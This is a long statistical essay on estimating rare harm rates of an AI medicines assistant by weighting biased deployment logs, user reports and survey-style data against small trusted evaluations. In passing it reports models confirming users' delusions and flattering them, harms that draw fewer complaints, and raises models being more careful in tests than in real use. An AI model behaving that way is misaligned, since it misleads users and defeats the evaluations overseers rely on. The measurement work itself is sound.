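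That 7% assumes the developer knows the right weight. If the developer chooses it from the data, the estimate may be worse than one from the trusted runs alone, as happened in the job-training simulations when the bias was moderate. With a few hundred trusted runs, the possible gain may justify that risk. With several thousand, the developer would do better to report the trusted rate alone, unless there is good evidence that the log's bias is much smaller than 0.4 points.

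## Feedback buttons, vaccine surveys and whether self-selection acts like hidden confounding

Few people rate a chatbot's answers. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant that programmers at Google use. Over nine weeks, 372 programmers sent it about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%, and rated at least one reply in 2% of the conversations.

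People choose when to leave those ratings, and their choice may depend on how good or bad the answer was. If the ratings came from a random 0.6% of replies instead, their small number would only add chance error. Self-selection differs from confounded model choice because it affects which conversations leave a rating or complaint, not which model a person uses.

### One set of reports and two wrong rates

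Suppose the medicines assistant has a report button, and pharmacists read every report, so there are no labelling errors. The harm is again a lethal combination of drugs, which the assistant recommends in 0.1% of conversations with Welsh speakers. Let r₁ be the chance that a user reports a harmful conversation, and r₀ the chance that a user reports a harmless one.

The odds of harm are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Reporting multiplies the top of that fraction by r₁ and the bottom by r₀, so

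odds of harm among reports = true odds of harm × r₁/r₀.

If r₁ is 20% and r₀ is 1%, users report 20 of the 100 harms in the log of 100,000 conversations and 999 of the 99,900 harmless conversations. The harm rate among reports is 20 out of 1,019, or 1.96%, almost 20 times the true rate of 0.1%. Dividing the 20 reported harms by all 100,000 conversations instead gives 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate.

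No discount factor makes the first figure useful. By the squared-error formula, a log whose rate is 1.96% when the true rate is 0.1% is worth about 3 trusted runs. The second figure is worth about 1,500, which is less impressive than it sounds because a log with no reports at all would be worth about 1,000.

### What the two problems have in common

Hidden confounding and self-selection can both come from an unrecorded trait, such as how much a user trusts the assistant. A user who trusts it completely may be more likely to describe symptoms carelessly, which makes a dangerous answer more likely, and may also be less likely to suspect that the answer was wrong. Collecting more records wouldn't remove the resulting error.

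Nothing in the log reveals the size of the error. The developer sees 20 harmful reports and 999 harmless ones in 100,000 conversations, and each of these explanations fits the numbers perfectly:

| True harm rate | Share of harmful conversations reported | Share of harmless conversations reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 100% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 2% | 1.0% |

The last column hardly changes because nearly all conversations are harmless, so the developer can read r₀ almost directly from the log. The developer still needs r₁, the chance that a harmed user complains.

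Asking everyone for feedback can limit how much the responses overstate the rate of harm. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports 96 feedback submissions for 111 conversations among 11 study participants, a ratio of 86.5%. (One submission could cover several conversations, so the true response rate may have been higher.) If 86.5% of users with harmless conversations respond, r₁/r₀ can't be more than about 1.16, compared with about 170 if only 0.6% of them respond. So with the higher response rate, the rate of harm among responses can't be much too high. It could still be far too low, because the people who didn't respond might include everyone who came to harm.

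### Different remedies

A randomised experiment like the one Jin and Syrgkanis relied on deals with confounding in model choice, but not with self-selection in the use of the report button. In the example above, nobody chose between models because there was only one, yet the rate among reports is still 20 times too high.

Grading a random sample of conversations, whether or not anyone reported them, removes the reporting bias, because users no longer decide which conversations count. But if users chose their own models, the sample will still reflect differences between the people who chose each model.

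| | Confounded model choice | Self-selection into reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate of one model | Correct for the people who chose it | Wrong even for those people |
| Comparison of two models | Usually wrong | Can be correct |
| Assigning models at random | Removes the bias | Leaves the bias |
| Grading a random sample of conversations | Leaves the bias | Removes the bias |

So self-selection acts like hidden confounding when the developer wants to know a single model's rate for the whole target group, because both leave an unknown bias however large the log grows. Self-selection can act differently when the developer wants to compare models.

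### Why a comparison can survive

Suppose the developer randomly assigns users to one of two models. Model A gives lethal advice in 0.1% of conversations and model B in 0.2%, and users of both models report 20% of those conversations and 1% of the rest. Among reported conversations, the rate of lethal advice is 1.96% for A and 3.85% for B. Both rates are nearly 20 times too high, but the odds ratio between the models is 2.0, which is correct. The ratio of reporting rates, r₁/r₀, multiplies the odds for both models, so it cancels.

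Epidemiologists have long used the same fact in case-control studies. To find out whether smoking causes a rare cancer, they might recruit most of a region's patients with that cancer and only one in several thousand of the people without it. The share of cancer patients in such a study doesn't show how common the cancer is, but the odds ratio between smokers and non-smokers is still correct, provided smoking didn't affect who got into the study.

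The true difference between the two rates is 0.1 percentage points, but it becomes 1.9 points among reports and 0.02 points if the developer divides reported harms by all conversations. The ratio of reported harms per conversation is still 2.0 if r₁ is the same for both models, whereas the odds ratio among reports requires only that r₁/r₀ be the same. If the developer gave model B a larger report button that doubled every user's chance of clicking, reported harms per conversation would make B look four times as harmful as A, but the odds ratio among reports would still be 2.0.

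### When one model's users report less

If the reporting ratio differs between the models, then

odds ratio among reports = true odds ratio × (r₁/r₀ for model B) ÷ (r₁/r₀ for model A).

Suppose model B's explanations are so fluent that users notice half as many of its mistakes and report 10% of its harmful conversations instead of 20%. The odds ratio among reports falls to 1.0, and the two models look equally safe although B is twice as harmful. If users of B report only 5%, B looks twice as safe as A. Randomly assigning users to models doesn't remove this bias, because the models cause the difference in reporting.

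Some evidence suggests that users fail to complain about certain harms. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Most users who had apparently acted on a false belief that the model had supported still held it at the end of the conversation, so they had no reason to press a report button. A model that got better at confirming delusions could easily draw fewer complaints.

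In the same data, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common in rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, particularly after May 2025, which coincides with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to the models, and point out that the kinds of people who give feedback may have changed, as may users' trust in AI. Voluntary ratings alone can't separate these explanations.

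Drug regulators have the same problem on a larger scale, because they rely heavily on doctors and patients to report side effects voluntarily. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that people report only 5% to 10% of side effects. Low reporting distorts comparisons between drugs when the rate differs from one drug to another, and reporting rates vary widely. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a Canadian study found 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, of which only 4% had been reported to the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. If two equally dangerous drugs had reporting rates that far apart, one would appear to cause about 18 times as many reactions as the other.

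Reporting also changes for reasons unrelated to safety. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* lists the age of the drug, the severity of the reaction, who is reporting, media attention and changes in the law, and concludes that nobody can work out how much each contributes. A newly released language model could attract more complaints just because people are paying attention to it. When European law changed in 2012, the extra reports came mainly from patients and other members of the public, and were about less serious reactions. A change like that lowers the share of reports that describe serious reactions, even if no drug has become safer.

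The best remedy is to measure the reporting rate directly. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) did this for two kinds of eye drops by comparing voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the side effects per 10,000 doses found by a study that actively looked for them. A developer could similarly use a classifier to search the log for harms without using the reports. If pharmacists confirmed 50 harms found this way, and users had reported 10 of them, r₁ would be about 20%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The 20 reported harms would then imply about 100 in all. This assumes that users are no more likely to report the harms the classifier finds than the ones it misses. If obvious mistakes are easier for both users and the classifier to spot, the estimate of r₁ will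 be too high and the estimated harm rate too low.

### Small correlations and large errors

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for the error that self-selection causes. Meng wanted to know whether to trust a 5% survey sample more than administrative records covering 80% of a population.

Give each member of the population a value Y, such as 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, and a marker R, which is 1 if the data include that member and 0 if they don't. The average of Y in the data is the average of R × Y divided by the average of R. Subtracting the population average of Y leaves the covariance of R and Y divided by f, the fraction of the population in the data. The covariance equals ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), where ρ is the correlation between R and Y and σ is the standard deviation of Y. Therefore

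error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It would be zero on average in a random sample. The formula is pure algebra, so it holds however people decide to respond, as long as the recorded values of Y are true.

In the medicines example, σ is 0.032 and 1.02% of conversations produce a report, so the middle factor is 9.9. The error of 1.86 percentage points corresponds to a ρ of only 0.06, which most researchers would call negligible. This ρ has such a large effect because the reports cover a small fraction of conversations. If they covered 80%, the middle factor would be 0.5.

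The formula also gives the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate on average:

equivalent random sample = f ÷ ((1 − f) × ρ²).

For the report button, this comes to about 3, the same as the squared-error formula gives, because both divide σ² by the squared bias. Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Survey data suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for stated intention to vote for Donald Trump. With a defect that small, responses from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The typical error would be about 2.5 percentage points, while the textbook standard error would be 0.03 points.

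Under random sampling, ρ shrinks as the population grows, but it need not shrink when people select themselves. If the same share of a larger population responds in the same way, the error stays the same while the stated margin of error falls. When combining sources, Meng advises giving small, high-quality ones far more weight than their size suggests, and a low η for the log has this effect.

### A quarter of a million responses a week

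The COVID-19 vaccination campaign gave statisticians a rare chance to measure such an error, because US authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three surveys with the official count of adults who had received at least one dose. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran the largest with Facebook, which invited a random sample of its active users each day.

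| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 (percentage points) | Range if the official count is off by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 | 14 to 20 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 | 1 to 7 |

The first row is based on levels of 70% in the Facebook survey and 53% in the official count (Harvard, 2021). An error that large makes the 250,000 responses worth about 9 random ones, and Bradley and colleagues put the figure at less than 10 for April. A data defect correlation of only about 0.01 is enough to produce that error. But the smallest survey's 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Its organisers recruited people by post from a list of addresses, and gave internet access and tablets to those who had none.

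Adjusting for recorded characteristics removed only part of the error. The Facebook survey's weights did not cover education, and the share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 percentage points lower in the weighted sample than in the population. But the Census survey did adjust for education and race, and its estimate of vaccination was still 14 percentage points too high. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political views may have affected both vaccination and willingness to answer. If so, political views were an unrecorded common cause, much like a confounder.

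Some of the error may have come from inaccurate answers rather than from who responded. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped design the Facebook survey, point out in *Big data, big problems* that respondents can misunderstand a question or give the answer that sounds more acceptable. The two large surveys asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had been, and the possible answers included themselves and relatives. An unvaccinated person may have found that question easier to answer truthfully. Nobody tested the two wordings on the same people, so the 17 points measure the total error, and self-selection may account for only part of it.

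The surveys also show when fit to trusted data is a safe guide. Suppose an analyst had treated Axios–Ipsos as the trusted source and the Facebook survey as the log. With the Facebook data at full weight, the pooled estimate would have been almost exactly 70%. But the Axios–Ipsos estimate was about 57%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gap was around eight standard errors. Any of the rules that set η by agreement would have rejected the Facebook data. The bias was detectable because vaccination, unlike the harms in the Welsh example, was common.

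A small survey can also be biased. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares the Indian version of the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, to a designed survey of 2,700 people. The large survey was 37 percentage points too high on average, and the small one was 14 points too high. An analyst who set η by the gap between the two would have rejected the large survey but still reported an estimate about 14 points too high.

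### Comparing states with a biased survey

Reinhart and Tibshirani mainly object that they built the survey to compare places and follow trends, not to estimate national levels. They were replying to an earlier draft of Bradley and colleagues' paper, which estimated that the survey was equivalent to a random sample of 20 people. To test how well the survey compares places, they ranked the states by vaccination rate in the survey and in the official figures, and measured the agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. They then simulated random samples of different sizes to find how many people a sample would need to rank the states equally well.

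For ranking the states by vaccination rate, the survey responses were as informative as a random sample of more than 70,000 early in the campaign, nearly 4,000 in late March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer of 2021. The early figure was so high because the states then had such similar rates that even a large random sample would have ranked them badly. For estimating the national rate, the same responses were only as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10.

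The survey didn't always compare states well. Bradley and colleagues found that its ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking in March, although this rose to 0.78 in May. Reinhart and Tibshirani also found that the survey exaggerated vaccination more in some states than in others. Ranking also requires less accuracy than a developer needs to tell whether a new model halves a harm rate, because errors affect a ranking only when they change the order.

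The Facebook survey exaggerated the increase in vaccination as well as the level, because its error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May. Reinhart and Tibshirani show that the error could grow even if nobody's willingness to respond changed. In their example, half the population is twice as likely to be vaccinated as the other half and four times as likely to respond, so it supplies 80% of the responses. If that half's vaccination rate is x, the true overall rate is 0.75x and the survey's rate is 0.9x, which is 1.2 times the true rate at every stage of the campaign. The error is 2 points when the true rate is 10%, and 10 points when it is 50%.

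In this example, the ratio between two dates is correct and the difference is 20% too large. When the outcome affects reporting, as with the report button, the odds ratio is correct. A developer seldom knows which mechanism applies, but this matters less for rare harms because their odds and rates are nearly equal. In either case, a ratio is safer to carry over from self-selected data than a difference, as long as the pattern of reporting is the same on both sides of the comparison.

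### Correcting simulated feedback

If the missing number is the chance that a dissatisfied user responds, an outside estimate of it should allow a correction. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested this idea at Cisco in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They used UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already scored, and counted an answer as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10. After they sorted the questions into 18 topics and dropped the 49% that fitted none of them, 10,232 answers remained. The true share of good answers was 62.5%.

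Morandi and Viswanathan simulated the feedback. For each topic, they drew a response rate for satisfied users between 2% and 12%, then multiplied it by a factor between 1 and some maximum to get the rate for dissatisfied users. They then hid the scores and tried to recover the 62.5% from the simulated feedback alone. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Maximum reporting ratio | Plain average of ratings | Adjusted for topic only | Separate reporting rates, vague priors | Separate reporting rates, informed priors |
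|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the error of the plain average as 25 to 43 points, but the results include errors as low as 2.5 points, when satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond. With a maximum ratio of 10 between the two groups' response rates, the models with vague priors were wrong by 22 to 33 points, and making them more flexible didn't help. One model that used the same two reporting rates for every topic overcorrected and estimated that 85% of answers were good.

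Morandi and Viswanathan attribute these failures to the same problem as in the report-button example. Each topic has two observed numbers, the positive and negative ratings, but three unknowns: the share of good answers and the two reporting rates. The successful model adds priors based on outside knowledge. It assumes that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, with a fair amount of uncertainty around both figures.

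With these priors the error stayed between 4 and 13 points. That is a large improvement when the bias is strong, but the test favored these priors. The 7% is exactly the average response rate that the simulation used for satisfied users, and Morandi and Viswanathan say they calibrated the prior to the simulator. When the assumed difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users was absent, the informed model was the worst of the four in the table. Its 95% interval was also wide, running from 38% to 72% at a maximum ratio of 10. In 50 repeated simulations, the intervals all contained the true value but were typically about 40 points wide.

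The simulated users were also easier to learn from than real ones. About 17% of their conversations got a rating at that setting, compared with 2% at Google, and they never gave a good answer a thumbs-down or a bad one a thumbs-up. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users sometimes gave bad answers a thumbs-up, which is the more worrying of the two errors.

Checking predictive fit would not have revealed these failures. The topic-only model was wrong by 26 points, but it predicted the pattern of ratings almost as well as the informed model did. Their leave-one-out cross-validation scores were −134.7 and −133.6, a difference well within chance. A model can predict well who will click and still be wrong about the people who don't. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem in the semaglutide study by scoring predictions only on trial patients. A developer who tuned η by how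 well the model predicted held-out user ratings would run into it.

### Outside knowledge for a rare harm

For ordinary satisfaction ratings, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from the feedback. If thumbs-down are twice as common as thumbs-up, the prior would be that dissatisfied users are twice as likely to respond as satisfied ones. This shortcut is exact only if half of all answers are good, but they argue that it is close enough when that share is between 30% and 70%.

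For a rare harm, the shortcut is circular. The report-button log contains 20 harmful reports and 999 harmless ones, so the shortcut would set r₁/r₀ to 0.02 when the true value is 20. Dividing the odds among reports by 0.02 then gives a harm rate of 50%, which is what the shortcut assumed. Implicit feedback is more plentiful but has the same weakness. Nam and colleagues used a language model to look for satisfaction or frustration in what programmers wrote next, and found it in about 8% of messages, with negative remarks about seven times as common as positive ones. A user can be frustrated by a correct answer or pleased with a wrong one. People who stopped using the assistant had tended to be more negative beforehand, so the log gradually loses some of its unhappiest users.

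Even a rough estimate of r₁ from a proper audit would be much more valuable. Suppose the developer could estimate r₁ with the uncertainty that Morandi and Viswanathan allow for their reporting ratio, a factor of about 1.8 either way at one standard deviation. Dividing the 20 reported harms by r₁ would then give a harm rate with a relative error of roughly 70%, including chance variation. By the squared-error formula, the corrected reports would be worth about 2,000 trusted runs, whereas the uncorrected rate among reports was worth 3. As in the job-training study, the developer has to correct the data before discounting them.

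### Discounting a comparison

A comparison between two models can often do without a full correction, because what matters is how much the reporting ratio differs between them. Suppose the developer assigned the models at random, gave both the same report button, and expects their reporting ratios to differ typically by a factor of 1.5. With 100,000 conversations for each model, users report 20 harms from model A and 40 from model B. The logarithm of the odds ratio then has a chance error of 0.28, and the expected difference in reporting adds an error of about 0.41. The formula that links η to the expected gap between sources becomes

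η = 0.28² ÷ (0.28² + 0.41²) ≈ 0.32.

The estimated odds ratio is 2.0, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 5.2. This is imprecise, but 400 trusted runs of each model would contain only about one harm in total and provide almost no information about the ratio. With ten million conversations per model, η would fall to about 0.005, but the interval would narrow only to 0.9 to 4.4 because the uncertainty about reporting would remain.

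The same calculation for a level gives an interval too wide to be useful. If the developer thinks that the odds among reports are typically wrong by a factor of 20, the 95% interval for model A's harm rate runs from about 0.006% to 88%. The discount factor correctly reflects that the reports contain almost no information about the level until the developer learns something about r₁.

Discounting therefore suits a comparison when the developer has reason to think users notice and report harm about equally with both models. This might be true of a wrong dose that makes people ill soon afterwards. It probably isn't true of flattery, false reassurance or the confirming of delusions, because users have less reason to complain about a model that does these things more persuasively. For those harms, the developer would have to grade a random sample of conversations or test each model directly.

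## A water-use experiment and learning the bias from cases with known answers

The factor of 1.5 in that calculation came from the developer's judgement. A developer with no idea how large the bias might be would have to give the log no weight, however many records it held. *The illusion of learning from observational research* (Gerber, Green and Kaplan, 2004) made this argument about political science, where researchers often combine small experiments with observational studies, in which nobody assigned the treatment at random. It argued that the observational studies add no information about the treatment's effect unless researchers already know something about the bias.

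### Why an unknown bias leaves the log with no weight

The argument needs only two lines:

trusted rate = true rate + chance error (standard error s)

log rate = true rate + bias + chance error (standard error s₀)

Suppose the analyst's uncertainty about the bias is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation γ. The log's rate then misses the true rate with variance s₀² + γ². Weighting each source by one over its variance gives the log a share of

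s² ÷ (s² + s₀² + γ²).

For the Welsh-speaking users, s is about 0.35 percentage points and s₀ is 0.03. If γ is 0.4 points, the log gets 43% of the weight. If γ is 4 points, it gets less than 1%. As γ grows without limit, both this share and the matching discount factor, η = s₀²/(s₀² + γ²), fall to zero, so anyone who picks an η above zero is claiming that the bias is limited in size.

Few people know as little about bias as the argument assumes. Pepinsky (2018), in *Bias, Learning, and Observational Research*, replies that researchers do have beliefs about bias, and that someone with none would find no result more surprising than any other. For example, a developer whose log showed dangerous doses in 40% of conversations would immediately suspect the flagging process. But such beliefs may be inaccurate. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic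 error in safety surveillance*, say that in their experience people severely underestimate bias, especially in studies they designed themselves.

Achen, in *RCTs versus Observational Research*, objects that the argument treats the experiment as flawless. An experiment on voters in a Michigan Republican primary may be a poor guide to Democrats in a Louisiana general election. If the trusted rate has its own possible bias, with standard deviation δ, the log's share becomes

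(s² + δ²) ÷ (s² + δ² + s₀² + γ²).

With δ at 0.3 points and γ at 0.4, the log's share rises from 43% to 57%. If δ were unlimited and γ modest, the experiment would get no weight. Achen considers both extremes misleading and concludes that the weights depend on judgement about the particular studies.

### Four assumptions about the bias

Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*, try to replace some of that judgement with data. (Donald Green is an author of both this paper and the 2004 argument.) They use empirical Bayes, which means estimating a prior from the data instead of choosing it beforehand. Their model has one experiment and many observational studies of the same effect. Each study has its own bias, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance γ². If μ and γ were known, the best estimate would be

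[experiment ÷ s² + sum of (study − μ) ÷ (s₀² + γ²)] ÷ [1 ÷ s² + sum of 1 ÷ (s₀² + γ²)],

and its variance would be one over the second bracket. Wu and colleagues prove what happens under four different assumptions about μ and γ.

With a flat prior on each bias, γ is infinite and every study's term becomes zero. The estimate and its interval are then the same as those from the experiment alone, as Gerber and colleagues argued.

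If the analyst assumes that the biases average zero and estimates only γ, the studies become useful again, because their errors cancel and the error of the combined estimate shrinks towards zero as studies accumulate. Social scientists make a similar assumption when they combine several methods in the hope that their flaws will offset one another. Wu and colleagues don't find the assumption credible in general, and it would be a bad one for deployment logs that share a classifier. If the classifier raises false alarms in every log, the estimates from all the logs are too high, and averaging a hundred of them doesn't remove the error.

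Estimating μ from the same studies removes the benefit of including them. The data show only how far the studies lie from the experiment on average, so the fitted μ equals that gap. Subtracting it makes the studies' average equal the experiment's result, so adding the studies doesn't change the estimate. But the stated variance still shrinks as if they were new evidence. If γ and all the standard errors are 1, adding 100 studies cuts the stated standard deviation from 1 to 0.14, while the real one stays at 1. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true effect only about 22% of the time.

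The fourth theorem adds calibration studies, which apply the same observational method to a case whose true effect is known, usually to be zero. Any difference between the estimated and known effects must be due to bias or chance. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, from a trial of hormone therapy, participants who took their hormone pills as prescribed seemed to have a lower risk of death than those who didn't, even after adjustment for other characteristics. The same pattern appeared in the placebo group. The placebo couldn't have protected them, so the difference measures the bias of comparing people who take their pills with people who don't. With enough cases like this, the analyst can estimate μ and γ without using the experiment, and the combined error again shrinks towards zero as both kinds of study accumulate.

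A developer with one log for a rare group can't expect to eliminate the error, because that log's bias may still differ from the average. Calibration can still provide a value of μ to subtract and a value of γ for setting η.

Wu and colleagues simulated the method with a true effect of 1, an average bias of 0.5, and γ and all standard errors equal to 1. They used between 5 and 1,000 studies of each kind and repeated each setting 10,000 times. The mean squared error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of studies. Their formulas imply that five studies of each kind would halve the experiment's error if γ were known, and that 100 of each would cut it by about 96%.

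The intervals are less reliable than the estimates. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, point out that the method treats the fitted μ and γ as exact, which makes intervals too narrow, particularly when there are few calibration studies. In the simulated setting with 100 studies of each kind, the stated standard deviation is 0.14 but the typical error is about 0.20, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the truth about 84% of the time. Adding more studies would fix this only if the calibration studies came to outnumber the others. Polson and colleagues recommend giving μ and γ their own priors and averaging over their plausible values, which takes little computation with modern software.

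### Letters to households in Atlanta

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on a field experiment that Paul Ferraro and Juan José Miranda analysed. In 2007, a water utility near Atlanta sent one of three mailings to randomly chosen households, about 11,700 for each mailing, and nothing to about 71,800 others. The most effective mailing combined water-saving tips, an appeal to the public good and a comparison of the household's water use with the county median. In the full sample, it reduced water use in the summer of 2008 by 0.48 in the paper's units.

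To imitate a small experiment, Wu and colleagues split these households and the controls into 100 parts of about 835 households each and kept the random assignment in just one. In each of the other 99, they reweighted the households so that, for example, heavy water users were more likely to have received the letter, and then estimated the letter's effect without correcting for this. For each part, they also invented a treatment that had no effect but whose assignment depended on the same characteristics, and used it for calibration.

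| Analysis | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Expected squared error relative to the small experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | −1.40 | −4.89 to 2.08 | 1 |
| Average bias estimated without calibration | −1.40 | −1.84 to −0.97 | 1/4.4 |
| Calibrated empirical Bayes | −0.58 | −0.90 to −0.27 | 1/110 |
| Full experiment | −0.48 | −0.86 to −0.10 | 1/107 |

The last column adds each analysis's stated variance to its squared error, taking the full experiment's estimate as the truth. The second row appears to improve only because it has a narrower interval around the same wrong estimate, and that interval excludes −0.48. Calibration reduced the gap between the estimate and the full result from 0.92 to 0.10.

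The calibrated interval is narrower than the full experiment's, although both analyses draw on the same households, probably because of the understated uncertainty that Polson and colleagues describe. The intervals also imply that the small experiment supplied less than 1% of the weight in the calibrated estimate, so the estimate's accuracy depended almost entirely on the calibration being right. It was certain to be right in this test because Wu and colleagues gave the invented treatment exactly the same confounding as the letter.

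Real comparisons using the same experiment gave less consistent results. In *Essays on Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Policy Design and Evaluation*, Miranda Montero (2012) replaced the randomly assigned controls with households in neighbouring Fulton County. Careful matching and repeated measurements together reproduced the experimental result, but small changes to that procedure could give "grossly inaccurate" estimates. In *The performance of non-experimental designs in the evaluation of environmental programs*, Ferraro and Miranda (2014) used less detailed data and found that several common methods performed poorly and that even the best could be sensitive to the sample. The bias depends on the method as well as the data, so a calibration case is informative only if the analyst treats it exactly like the target. The households that received only tips could have served as a calibration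 case, since the tips alone had almost no effect.

### What a rule based on fit assumes

Choosing η by agreement, as the ELPD rule does, also requires learning about the bias from the data, but the data are only one log and one small trusted sample.

Suppose the developer assumes that μ is zero and picks the γ that makes the observed gap d most probable. Then

γ² = d² − s² − s₀², or 0 if this is negative.

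For the Welsh-speaking users, d is 0.4 points. With s at 0.35, γ is about 0.19 and η about 0.025, so the log counts as 2,500 trusted runs. But the developer could also justify calculating the trusted sample's standard error from the log's rate of 0.9% instead of the observed 0.5%, which raises s to 0.47. Because s then exceeds d, γ is zero, η is 1 and the log counts as 100,000 trusted runs.

The unstated assumption is that the bias is centred on zero, so that a small gap suggests a small bias. If the centre, μ, could be anything, the bias could account for any gap, and the trusted runs would give no information about how much weight to put on the log. Other rules based on fit don't include μ explicitly, but they also borrow most when the gap is small, which helps only if small biases are common.

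The assumption is plainly wrong for many logs. Suppose a developer knows that false alarms add about half a point to the log's rate. If that rate exactly matches the trusted rate, the match suggests that the trusted runs contained too many harms by chance. A rule based on fit would still give the log its greatest weight in this case.

### Calibration cases for a deployment log

A calibration case for a harm rate needs a known answer, which can be any rate that a large trusted evaluation has measured well, not only zero. The log's bias in that case is either its rate divided by the trusted rate or the difference between the two, whichever is more likely to carry over to cases without a known answer.

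Other harms in the same log are convenient for learning its bias, because some are common enough to measure. But a log's error can differ greatly from one harm to another, as OpenAI's figures showed. The same harm in larger groups is probably a better guide, since the definition, classifier and report button stay the same.

Suppose the developer has eight larger language groups, each with 5,000 trusted runs and about 25 harms. The logs overstate the trusted rates by a factor of 1.8 on average, and after allowing for chance error, this factor varies between groups by about 1.4 times in either direction. Dividing the Welsh log's 0.9% by 1.8 gives 0.5%. Allowing for the remaining uncertainty, the corrected log is worth about 1,500 trusted runs (η = 0.015), compared with about 310 for the uncorrected log.

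However, eight groups give only a rough idea of how much the bias varies. A 95% interval for that variation runs from a factor of about 1.2 to 2.2, so the log could be worth anywhere from 5,500 runs down to 300. This is an example of Polson and colleagues' objection, and the developer should average over the range instead of using the single figure of 1,500. The calibration also takes 40,000 trusted runs, which could be worthwhile if Welsh conversations are scarce, larger languages are easy to sample, and the same correction serves many rare groups.

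### Does the rare group have the same bias?

Calibration works only if the rare group's bias comes from the same distribution as the other groups' biases. Schuemie and colleagues, who use the idea in vaccine safety, call this assumption "a leap of faith", though a smaller one than assuming no bias. They studied the 2009 swine flu vaccine using 93 outcomes that it should not cause, such as a bruised toe. When they compared outcome rates in vaccinated people with rates from the previous year, the errors varied widely and were mostly overestimates. The errors were close to zero when they compared each person's weeks after vaccination with the same person's other weeks.

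Calibration helps little when the calibration cases don't share the bias it is meant to correct. Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, simulated studies of 50,000 people with an unmeasured confounder. Uncalibrated 95% intervals contained the true effect 31% of the time. Calibrating with five outcomes that the same confounder affected, to varying degrees, raised this to 91%. With five outcomes that it didn't affect, coverage was 36%, and using 30 such outcomes added only one percentage point.

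The developer can test the assumption among the larger groups by hiding each group's trusted rate in turn and predicting it from the log and the other groups. Schuemie and colleagues report that their negative controls passed a check of this kind. But the check wouldn't reveal that a classifier that works equally well in English, Spanish and French works badly in Welsh, which is possible. If the correction grows as languages get rarer, the developer should model that trend instead of using the average. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) similarly uses the features of advertising campaigns with randomised trials to predict the effects of campaigns without trials.

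The 400 Welsh test runs can reveal only a large error in the correction. At the corrected rate of 0.5%, the expected number of harms is two, and the pharmacists would have to find at least six to cast serious doubt on that rate. If the true rate were 0.9%, they would find six or more only about 16% of the time.

Conversations in which the harm is impossible offer a more precise check. An answer that mentions no dose can't give a dangerous one, so every flag on such an answer is a false alarm. If 60,000 of the 100,000 Welsh conversations mention no dose and the process flags 300 of them, the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, with a relative error of about 6%. Subtracting this rate from the log's 0.9% leaves 0.4%. If the true rate is 0.5% and the process misses a fifth of real harms, the corrected log is about as accurate as 4,200 trusted runs, without a pharmacist having to read anything. However,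 a classifier looking for dangerous doses may raise more false alarms when an answer does contain a dose. Pharmacists could check this by reading a sample of flagged answers that mention one.

These conversations also avoid a problem with calibrating against trusted evaluations. If the model is more careful in tests than in real use in every language, every log will look too high by a similar factor. The apparent bias in each larger group will then be easy to predict from the others, and the correction will lower an accurate Welsh log to the rate that the model shows only when tested.

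## A full calculation for one rare subgroup

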